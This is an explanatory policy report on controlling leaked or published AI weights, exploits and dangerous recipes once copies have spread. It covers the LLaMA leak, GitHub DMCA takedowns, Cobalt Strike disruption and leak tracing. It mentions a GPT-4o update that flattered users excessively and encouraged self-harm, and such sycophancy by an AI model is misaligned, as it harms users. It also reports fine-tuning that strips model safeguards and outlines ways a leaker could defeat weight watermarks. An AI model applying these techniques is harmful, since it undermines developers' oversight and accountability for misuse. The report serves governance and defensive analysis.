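# Governing dangerous AI models, exploits and recipes after copies have spread

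## What can still be controlled once copies have spread

The numerical weights of an AI model, a program that breaks into other people's computers and a laboratory method for making a virus can each be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A *hazardous artifact* is information that people can copy and that helps its holder cause serious harm. A *holder* is anyone who has a usable copy.

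Most efforts to control dangerous AI models, exploits and recipes come before copies spread. A laboratory guards its files, a journal declines a paper, or a company keeps a model on its own servers. When those efforts fail or the owner decides to publish, many people who don't know each other end up with copies. Since 2011 governments, companies and scientists have faced this with leaked and published AI models, cracked security software, an exploit that leaked from the US National Security Agency, and experiments on bird flu and horsepox. They could still take copies down, trace the people who misused them, control the materials and machines an attacker needs, strengthen defences, or agree among themselves on what to share. Some of these measures do very little against a determined holder.

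### Weights, exploits and patches

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mostly of *model weights*, numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The weights can nevertheless be copied like any other file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, usually without the training data.

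*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes what an existing model does, at a small fraction of the cost of building it. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of extra training on the wrong examples can undo that. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, and that a developer can at best make removing them laborious.

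A *vulnerability* is a software flaw, sometimes unnoticed for years, that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another user's files or run commands on a machine they don't own.

An *exploit* is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. An expert can take weeks to find a vulnerability and work out how to use it, but running the finished exploit may take almost no expertise.

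A *patch* is a software change that removes a vulnerability. An exploit for that vulnerability still works on every machine that lacks the patch. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and reaching users. This period is risky because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

A file that has spread is harder to recall than a car with bad brakes. A carmaker knows how many cars it built and roughly who bought them, each returned car is one fewer on the road, and most owners want the repair. With a file, nobody counts the copies, someone who hands over one may have kept another, and the holders who matter most are the least willing to cooperate.

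Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through OpenAI's servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

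Bengio and colleagues find that nobody can recall model weights once a developer has released them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which significantly hinders many casual misusers, but motivated people can still get the model from wherever somebody has rehosted or stored it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for recalling a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

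How much control remains depends on who has the copies. When there are only *a few known holders*, an authority can order each of them to delete the file, watch them, and threaten penalties if it spreads. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread at this stage, but would find it extremely difficult to check whether anyone had made another copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Even an honest developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted a model, because training a large model puts copies of the weights on many separate chips and saves many intermediate versions.

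When an artifact has *many unknown holders*, copies pass through forums, private messages and file-sharing networks, and nobody has a list of who holds them. Investigators can pursue the people they identify and hosts can remove the copies they find, but these measures reach only some of the holders. An artifact can move quickly from the first situation to this one. Meta gave its LLaMA weights only to researchers who asked for them, and a week later the weights were online.

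*Full publication* goes further still. The developer or author posts the artifact openly at a stable address where anyone can fetch it, and most holders may have ordinary uses for it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself. For a model found to be unacceptably dangerous after release, the framework can only recommend a shift to responses by hosting platforms and others around the model.

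### Harm as a product of five factors

The various countermeasures are easier to compare if one writes expected harm as a product:

*expected harm = N × m × a × p × D*

Expected harm is *N* × *m* × *a* × *p* × *D*, where *N* is the number of holders, *m* is the share of them who intend harm, *a* is the share of those who can use the artifact, *p* is the chance that an attack gets past the defences, and *D* is the damage a successful attack does. Suppose 10,000 people hold an exploit. Ten of them (one in 1,000) intend harm, and one of those ten can use it. That person's attack has a 20 percent chance of success and would cost the victims $1 million if it succeeded. The expected harm is therefore $200,000, and halving any one factor would halve it.

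The formula is a way to organize the factors, but its numbers are invented, and for most real artifacts nobody has good estimates of *m* or *a*. It assumes that each capable attacker attacks once, though a real one might attack hundreds of times, and an average can hide a small chance of catastrophe. Changing one factor can also change another. If a takedown removes the copies held by 5,000 curious people but none of those held by the ten who intend harm, *N* falls by half, *m* doubles, and expected harm stays the same. The formula is useful for checking which factor a measure changes and whether a change in another factor cancels the gain.

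| Lever | Main factor | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown: a host, a court or the police removes a copy, or a service that depends on it | *N* | Fewer people come across a usable copy |
| Chokepoints: control of something scarce that holders still need, such as computing power or synthetic DNA | *a* | Some holders cannot put their copy to use |
| Attribution and punishment: establishing who leaked or misused the artifact, and penalising them | *m* | People who expect to get caught may hold back |
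| Defence: patches, detection, vaccines, backups | *p* and *D* | Attacks fail more often or do less damage |
| Norms: what professionals agree to publish, host or build | *N* and *a* | Fewer copies circulate, and fewer easy tools for using them |

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread, as a society must after a leak. It traces harm through five stages (development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact) and places three kinds of measure at the later stages. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. The target company can make its employees' contact details hard to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such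 messages (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that the stolen files mislead whoever buys them (remedy). Avoidance lowers *m* and *a*, defence lowers *p*, and remedy lowers *D*.

Punishment counts as avoidance in this scheme because the threat of it deters people before they use the artifact, even though a court acts only after the harm. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, where an attacker gives up because the attack has become too hard.

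Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to come up with candidate measures, but they do not claim that their examples work. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found little concrete evidence on how effective most such measures are against harms from AI.

One skilled holder can raise the factor *a* for everybody else. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of a model's developer. An ordinary user cannot remove the safeguards from a very large model, but a professional team can do so once and release the altered version for ordinary users to download.

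Limiting access to computing power is also becoming a less effective way to control AI models. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) looked at benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power behind known disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, assuming the attackers had used small open models. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware, and ten older Nvidia chips, together worth a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even his upper estimates. The ordinary business and research tasks he measured for comparison needed more computing power, so a limit tight enough to stop the campaigns would stop legitimate users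 first. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough for every one of these campaigns. Tse and colleagues think, however, that the expense of running and altering the largest models still concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced actors for now.

### Two sums about takedown

Suppose 1,000 copies of an artifact exist, and a removal campaign eliminates each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, ten copies survive, and even one is enough for copying to resume. The chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. To have an even chance of eliminating every copy, the campaign would need a success rate of about 99.93 percent per copy.

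The result depends heavily on the assumption that each copy is removed independently of the others. If all 1,000 copies sat on one company's servers, a single court order might remove them all. Removals are closer to independent when the copies are on private drives in dozens of countries, but a 0.99 chance of removing each one is then very optimistic.

The second calculation is for copies that people keep reposting. If people repost 20 copies a day and each stays up for 7 days, 140 are online at any time. If hosts remove copies faster and each lasts only 1 day, 20 are online. The number online is the daily reposts multiplied by the days each copy lasts, so it stays above zero as long as people keep reposting and removal takes any time. Cutting the number from 140 to 20 is still useful, because a casual searcher will find dead links and may give up. A determined searcher needs only one of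 the remaining 20, or a private copy, which the count excludes.

Takedown can make copies harder to find without eliminating them. How much this reduces harm depends on *displacement*, which is users moving to another copy, host or tool after a takedown. If everyone who intends harm moves and only the curious give up, the takedown prevents almost no harm.

### When publication helps defenders

Copies also reach people who want to prevent harm, so a wider spread can raise *N* and lower *p* at the same time. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the factors that determine which effect is larger. The effect on attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The effect on defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will start to work on a solution, whether a good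 solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

Programmers can often patch a software vulnerability within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less. These facts support the custom of telling the software's maker first and the public later.

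Defenders in other fields seem to gain less from published knowledge. Knowing how to make a virus helps them little if nobody can make a vaccine, as with HIV. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems lock by lock. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but is no use to people building shelters.

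Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what is released. A scientific insight helps the most capable attackers, who may have been one step short of it. A ready-made exploit also helps "script kiddies", people who run other people's attack tools without understanding them. Published model weights help people who could never have afforded to train the model.

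Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. When they wrote, criminals had recently used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't change employees' habit of recognising their boss by voice. The argument is theoretical and covers only security, so it leaves out what open research does for science and the economy. It also addresses people who have yet to decide whether to publish. Once copies have spread, only the part about defenders still applies, namely whether a fix exists and how fast it can spread.

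### What the artifact adds

A dangerous artifact can add little harm if attackers already have something as good. *Marginal risk* is the expected harm with the artifact minus the expected harm without it. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question about open models and found the evidence on it quite limited.

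Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat and the attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Applying the steps themselves, they found that open image models added considerable risk of fake intimate pictures of real people, because a fine-tuned model let non-experts do what had previously taken skill. They judged the added risk low for the automated search for software flaws.

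The second verdict shows how quickly such judgments can become outdated. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited AI agents that find previously unknown software flaws, which helps whichever side finds a flaw first.

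Developers now compare a model with existing technology when they decide whether to release it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. Because so little can be done about an open-weight model after release, they put more emphasis than in earlier OpenAI releases on what the model would add to existing technology. They tested it against closed models and open ones already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and examined how far and how easily a determined user could push its abilities.

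The weakness of this method is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. Ten successive releases that each raise risk by 5 percent over the previous level would all pass a test that allowed 5 percent, but together they would raise it by 63 percent. Shevlane and Dafoe object to the related excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

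The same comparison helps to decide whether a countermeasure is worth the effort once copies have spread. Removing a model from a website achieves little if an equally capable one is easy to get elsewhere, but more if the next best tool is much worse or takes skills that most would-be attackers lack.

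## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. It published the code for running the models, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a non-commercial licence. According to the instructions on Meta's code page, *LLaMA*, the company emailed each approved applicant a signed link, a web address containing a credential that unlocked the download.

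A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the complete set on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another. CyberScoop soon found several torrents in circulation. One user asked Meta to add the torrent link to its page on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement published in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended how it released models. Users had uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal. Hugging Face complied, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

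### What the notice of 20 March removed

The programmer Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn, explained in the GitHub repository *llama-dl* (a project folder that others can view and copy) that the leaker had mistakenly left their own signed link in a script packed with the torrent. The link still worked, and Presser published a script that used it to download all four models, 235 gigabytes in total, from Meta's servers in 19 minutes.

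Meta's fastest countermeasure was to close the link, which it did within hours. shawwn noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. By 3:58 a.m. he had put a copy of the weights on Cloudflare R2, a commercial storage service, and pointed the script there, ending a 75-minute interruption. The download now took 98 minutes, five times as long as before but still far less than the roughly six hours he estimated for the torrent.

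On 20 March, OpSec Online, a firm acting for Meta, sent GitHub a copyright notice about the llama-dl repository. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), the firm listed only llama-dl's address but stated that most of the repository's forks infringed to the same extent. A *fork* is a copy of a repository that another user makes in their own account and that stays linked to the original. GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories.

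GitHub removed about 403 copies of llama-dl, give or take any forks whose owners had changed them. llama-dl was a download tool consisting of a page of instructions and a short script. It held no weights, so it is inaccurate to describe this as a removal of LLaMA from GitHub, as people have done. The notice did not affect the weights on Cloudflare's servers, in the torrents or on private drives. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it for as long as the storage it downloaded from stayed online, and a copy of the repository survived on a code-hosting site outside GitHub.

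### How a copyright takedown works

Meta's notice relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. A website that stores its users' files could owe up to $150,000 in damages on a single claim of infringement. The Act shields the site from that liability if it follows a set procedure, so hosts have a strong reason to cooperate. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* lays out the steps:

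1. The copyright owner checks that it owns the work and that the use is neither authorised nor fair use (a legal exception for some kinds of copying), then sends a notice under penalty of perjury.
2. GitHub checks that the notice contains the required details, publishes it and passes it to the user. It does not judge who is right.
3. If the owner claims that the entire repository infringes, GitHub disables it promptly. If the complaint concerns only some of the files, the user first gets about one business day to change or delete them.
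4. The user may send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake.
5. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to show that it has sued. If it hasn't, GitHub restores the repository.

Copyright owners normally have to list every fork they want removed. But when a network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them if the owner swears that they have reviewed a representative number and believe most infringe as much as the original. OpSec's notice included that statement.

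The procedure requires a host, which a torrent doesn't have. A torrent link contains a digital fingerprint of the files. The user's software finds other people who have pieces of the files, downloads the pieces from them and checks them against the fingerprint. Users who have finished downloading can keep supplying others. A website can delete the link, but anyone can repost it because it is just a short string of characters, and the exchange of files doesn't depend on the website.

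That leaves individual users and their internet providers. Record labels have sued providers. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, a US jury in 2022 awarded them about $47 million against Grande Communications, which had not cut off customers who repeatedly infringed. Grande appealed. The threat of such a verdict may discourage people who share music every week, but it does little to deter someone who needs to download a model only once.

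Plagiarism Today, drawing on Business Insider, reports that the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the content, that GitHub restored the repository it had removed, and that Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. Three years later, SourcePulse's *llama-dl* page still listed the repository on GitHub, with 4,143 stars.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

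Meta did not sue, so no court had to decide whether copyright covers LLaMA's weights, and the question remains unresolved for models in general. US copyright protects original expression by a human author, but a training program set the 65 billion numbers in the largest LLaMA, adjusting them until the model predicted text better. On this view, the weights are more like a machine's settings than a book. GitHub warns copyright owners that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable, and that the DMCA procedure covers only copyrighted material.

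Developers can reply that their engineers chose the training data, the model's structure and the training process, and that these choices shaped the weights. Copyright protects a compiled program even though another program, the compiler, produced the final file. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while most of the text used to train a language model came from other people. Critics also pointed out that Meta was asserting copyright in a model it had trained on other people's copyrighted works without permission. Against llama-dl, Meta would also have had to argue that helping people download the weights was an infringement.

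Meta's licence bound only the researchers who had accepted it. Someone who downloaded the weights from a torrent had agreed to nothing, so Meta's claim against that person depended largely on copyright. Legal letters can still work on people who are easy to find and want to obey the law. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a software project deleted its versions of Llama models after receiving a notice on Meta's behalf.

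### What people did with the model

Within days of the leak, programmers got the models to run on less powerful hardware, so a larger share of the people who had the weights could use them. They stored the weights with fewer digits of precision, a technique known as *quantisation*, which reduced the memory the models needed. One user ran the 65-billion-weight version on a single data-centre chip that rented for $1.50 an hour. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion version on a MacBook, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on ordinary computers.

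Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They put a demonstration online but held back the weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that careful researchers were respecting Meta's terms while people with worse intentions could ignore them. The article also describes a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Its maker, Alfredo Ortega, said he had obtained LLaMA legitimately. If so, tighter security against leaks would not have prevented the chatbot, though stricter vetting of applicants might have.

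In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, given how few protections it had built into the release. They asked how many researchers it had approved, what risks it had assessed beforehand and how it had tracked the model since, including any takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers. That would have kept researchers from getting the files, but ruled out some research that needs the weights.

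Meta told Fortune (2023) in March that it would go on sharing its models. On 18 July, less than five months into its campaign to take down copies of LLaMA, it released Llama 2, a better successor trained on 40 percent more data. Anyone could download the weights, and many businesses could use them commercially. After that, there was little point in chasing copies of the older model.

Open release also produced benefits that a successful recall would have prevented. Meta (2024) gave the US Copyright Office a list that included OpenBioLLM, a free biomedical model that researchers at Saama AI Labs fine-tuned from Llama 3, and a service in India that uses Llama to answer young mothers' questions about early childhood. But these were built on versions Meta published, so they are evidence about openness in general more than about the leak.

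The alleged military use of Meta's models in China became known because researchers there had described their work in a paper. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for handling military intelligence. Meta said any such use was unauthorised.

### The harms people feared and the harms they found

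The senators feared spam, fraud, malware, invasions of privacy and harassment. They cited a comparison in which ChatGPT refused to write a note begging for money while pretending to be someone's son, but LLaMA wrote it. They listed fewer and milder cases of actual misuse. People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn the Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. The worst abuses in the letter involved other systems. People had made fake pornography with the image generator Stable Diffusion and had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing.

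The begging note also shows why a refusal test is a poor measure of added harm. A fraudster can write one note in a few minutes without a model. A model adds more when the fraudster wants 10,000 different notes in good English or hundreds of conversations at once. The senators had no evidence of anyone doing either with LLaMA.

shawwn had predicted as much in March. He recalled similar warnings in 2019 about GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and observed that it had caused no widespread harm. He did not claim that this would hold for ever, and thought that giving the public such models might become dangerous at some point within ten years.

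The short list of reported misuses is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed others. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that criminals used LLaMA to run a large fraud in 2023. A year without reports should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if such a fraud had a 90 percent chance of being discovered, but only to about 47 percent if the chance of discovery was 10 percent.

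For fraud and spam, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. A closed model's developer can review what its customers do and ban some of them, but Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can do this centrally for weights that people run on their own machines. A fraudulent email also doesn't show which model wrote it. The absence of reports is better evidence about conspicuous harms. LLaMA probably did not enable a disaster on the scale of a major cyberattack, because investigators would have had every reason to look for the cause.

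### WizardLM 2 and the Claude Code source

A company can lose control of a model within hours even if nobody leaks it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it a few hours later. Nobody had found the model to be dangerous, but the researchers had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

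Anthropic's attempt to contain a leak in 2026 went wrong in a different way. Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to models on Anthropic's servers. Trend Micro explains that a packaging error added to one release a file that let anyone recover the tool's source code, about 512,000 lines. The leak did not include the model weights. Within hours, users had copied the code to thousands of GitHub repositories.

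Anthropic sent GitHub a notice about one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. It included the same sworn statement about a representative number of forks that Meta's agent had used. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of about 8,100 repositories. GitHub took down 20,517 projects in all of 2023, according to TorrentFreak (2024), so it disabled about two-fifths as many in response to this one notice.

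Many of the 8,100 repositories had nothing to do with the leak. According to AI-Radar, they were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, where the company invites outsiders to report bugs and propose fixes. Live in the Future cites Daniel San, a developer whose fork held only examples, documentation and add-on instructions. Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the removal to the original repository and the 96 forks it had listed, about 1.2 percent of the total. Its staff blamed "a communication mistake", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

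GitHub's rule for large networks spares the copyright owner from inspecting thousands of forks, on the assumption that linked repositories have much the same contents. That assumption was reasonable for llama-dl, a tiny project that people forked to have a copy of the script. It failed for Claude Code because the network also contained a large legitimate project. Developers who had done nothing wrong lost access to their own work, and without Anthropic's retraction each would have had to file a counter-notice and wait up to two weeks. Anthropic also annoyed the people who help find its bugs.

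The removal did not contain the code. Copies had reached decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices, according to wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*. Other programmers also rewrote the program, in a version that heise online's *Claude Code Leak* calls Claw-Code. Copyright covers how a program is written, not what it does, so an independent rewrite is much harder to remove than a copy.

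GitHub has kept the rule. In November 2026, the games company Take-Two complained about a project for running leaked files of *Grand Theft Auto VI* on a PC, and GitHub processed the notice against 3,007 repositories, according to The Raytrace's *Take-Two asks GitHub to remove Grand Theft Auto VI PC project* (2026).

### Tracing a leak to its source

Mistral, a French AI company, hardly tried to remove its leaked model. In January 2024 an unidentified model named "Miqu" appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests. Users wondered whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, then explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model in quantised and watermarked form. On the file's Hugging Face page, he suggested only that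 the poster might consider giving credit. Mistral had little reason to worry, since it had moved on to newer models and nobody was treating this one as a danger.

A watermark can help to trace a leak if each recipient's copy carries a different one. Mensch did not say how Mistral's worked or whether it led the company to the employee. In one simple design, the developer adds a tiny amount, *ε*, to some of the weights and subtracts it from others, using a secret random pattern for each customer, and the model behaves as before.

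If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by the matching sign (+1 or −1) in one customer's pattern, and takes the average. The result is close to *ε* for the customer whose copy leaked and close to zero for all the others, because the pluses and minuses cancel. Such a mark can survive later changes to the weights. If quantisation has shifted every weight by a random error ten times as large as *ε*, averaging over a million weights shrinks that error by a factor of 1,000, the square root of a million, to one hundredth of *ε*.

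A determined leaker can get around these marks. Several customers can weaken every mark by averaging their copies, although two would not be enough in this example, because each mark would fall only by half and the developer could identify both customers. A leaker can also rearrange a model's internal units without changing its behaviour, which scrambles the pattern until the developer works out the original order. Or the leaker can train a new model on the old one's answers and publish that, since it contains none of the original weights. Even an intact mark identifies only the customer, not the person who leaked the copy, who may be an employee or an intruder in the customer's network.

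LLaMA's signed link was a cruder mark. Meta could presumably have matched it to an application, but only because the leaker forgot to delete the link.

Investigators may also want to establish *model provenance*, meaning which earlier model a given model was built from. Exact copies are easy to recognise. BitTorrent's fingerprint check confirmed that shawwn's files were identical to those in the torrent, but the check would have failed if a single weight had been changed. For altered models, investigators can compare the weights directly. Light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values, whereas the weights of two models trained separately from random starting values barely correlate.

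When the suspect model runs behind a website, investigators can see only its answers. They can give the same 1,000 prompts to the suspect, its supposed parent and unrelated models. If unrelated models match the parent's answer 40 percent of the time and the suspect matches it 60 percent of the time, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because random variation would be only about 1.5 percentage points. The suspect may descend from the parent, but the two developers may instead have used much the same training data, or one may have trained its model on the other's answers.

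A correct match can also mislead. Mistral had built Miqu on Meta's Llama 2, so a test against Llama 2 should have come out positive and would have pointed to Meta, which had no part in leaking Miqu. Casper and colleagues note that people often modify and redistribute open-weight models many times, frequently in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm. All these tests also need either the suspect model's weights or a way to query it, so an investigator who has only a phishing email can't run them.

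## Cracked copies of the security tool Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for breaking into computer networks. Many security testers, or red teams, have used it since it came out in 2012. Companies hire these testers to attack their networks and report how far they got. The software company HelpSystems, now called Fortra, bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike*. Fortra vets its customers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls.

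An attacker uses Cobalt Strike after finding a way into a network. A program called Beacon runs on the victim's computer and receives instructions from a control server that the operator has set up on the internet. The operator can use Beacon to run commands, copy files and install other programs. Criminals usually deliver Beacon by email, according to Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA). When the victim opens a link or an attachment, Beacon installs itself, and the operator then steals data or installs ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays.

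### How the copies spread

Cracking a program means disabling the checks that stop people from using it without a licence. Criminals have cracked many releases of Cobalt Strike. The Hacker News' *Google Identifies 34 Cracked Versions* (2022) reports that Google's researchers found 34 cracked versions that year. The oldest dated from November 2012, and the newest was only slightly behind the version then on sale. The source code also allegedly leaked in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases YARA Rules to detect and deter malicious Cobalt Strike attacks* (2022).

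The NCA says criminals have been downloading pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces and the dark web since the mid-2010s. The licensed product comes with training guides and videos, so a buyer of a pirated copy needed little skill or money. Bitdefender's *34 Cracked Versions of Cobalt Strike Hacking Tool Found in the Wild* reports that Google found the unauthorised copies as powerful as the licensed product.

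Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) ties cracked copies to attacks on the government of Costa Rica and on Ireland's health service. It links ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. These attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy. Microsoft also saw hackers working in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

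By then many people held cracked copies, most of them unknown, and Microsoft admitted that it did not know exactly who was running the criminal operations. Fortra asks file-sharing and social media sites to delete cracked copies and changes new releases so that old cracking methods stop working. Neither measure affects copies that criminals already have, which keep working without updates. The three campaigns that followed therefore tried to stop criminals from using the copies instead of trying to delete them.

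### Google's detection rules

In November 2022 Google published 165 YARA rules for Cobalt Strike. A YARA rule describes a pattern of text or bytes that security software searches for in files. Greg Sinclair, the engineer behind the rules, wanted to "move the tool back to the domain of legitimate red teams", according to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*.

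Google's detection rules had to catch criminals using Cobalt Strike without blocking the testers who pay for it. According to Security Affairs, each version of the tool contains roughly 10 to 100 template programs that it uses to build attacks, so a rule can identify the version as well as the tool. The cracked copies that Google saw in attacks were typically at least one release behind, so Google wrote its rules for the older versions and did not target the current one.

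The rules lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but only where a defender has installed them. They did not remove any copies, and they needed no legal authority. Attackers can also read the rules and alter a copy until it no longer matches them.

### The court order of March 2023

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted an order to Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare providers share information about security threats. The three had brought a civil case, a method Microsoft has used against malware since 2008. The case rested partly on copyright, because the criminals were using altered code from both Fortra and Microsoft. Programmers had written that code, so ownership was much clearer than for Meta's model weights.

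The order let Microsoft take over internet addresses and domain names that cracked copies used for their control servers, according to Health-ISAC's *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals*. When Beacon on an infected computer next tries to contact its control server, it no longer reaches the criminal. This can interrupt an attack that has already begun, which deleting a pirated copy from a website can't do.

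A court in New York has little power over a hosting company in another country, so for servers abroad the three organisations notified internet providers and national computer emergency teams and relied on their help. None of the three expected to stop the criminals for good. Microsoft said the action was "not one and done" and that it fully expected the criminals to try to recover. Health-ISAC's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, hoped mainly to cost them money and make them distrust one another.

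### Operation Morpheus

Police adopted the same approach on a larger scale. The NCA led Operation Morpheus with forces from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States, and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated it. The investigation began in 2021, and by its end security companies and police had shared almost 1.2 million technical clues, such as suspicious addresses, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024), a repost of Europol's announcement.

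In the week of 24 June 2024 they acted against 690 addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593, or 86 percent, were offline by the end of the week. Police took down some servers themselves. For others, police and private companies sent abuse notifications, which warn a provider that it may be hosting malware but leave the response to the provider. Enterprise Times' *NCA helps degrade illegal versions of Cobalt Strike* (2024) attributes the 97 addresses still online to providers that would not cooperate. No single law covered the whole operation. Each police force used its national powers, and a recent change to Europol's founding regulation allowed the agency to work more closely with private companies.

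The 593 addresses that the NCA called "instances" of Cobalt Strike were servers, and taking them down did not destroy the operators' copies of the software. An operator who lost a server could rent another and install Cobalt Strike again, but would probably lose the connections to victims that ran through the old one.

### The fall that Fortra reports

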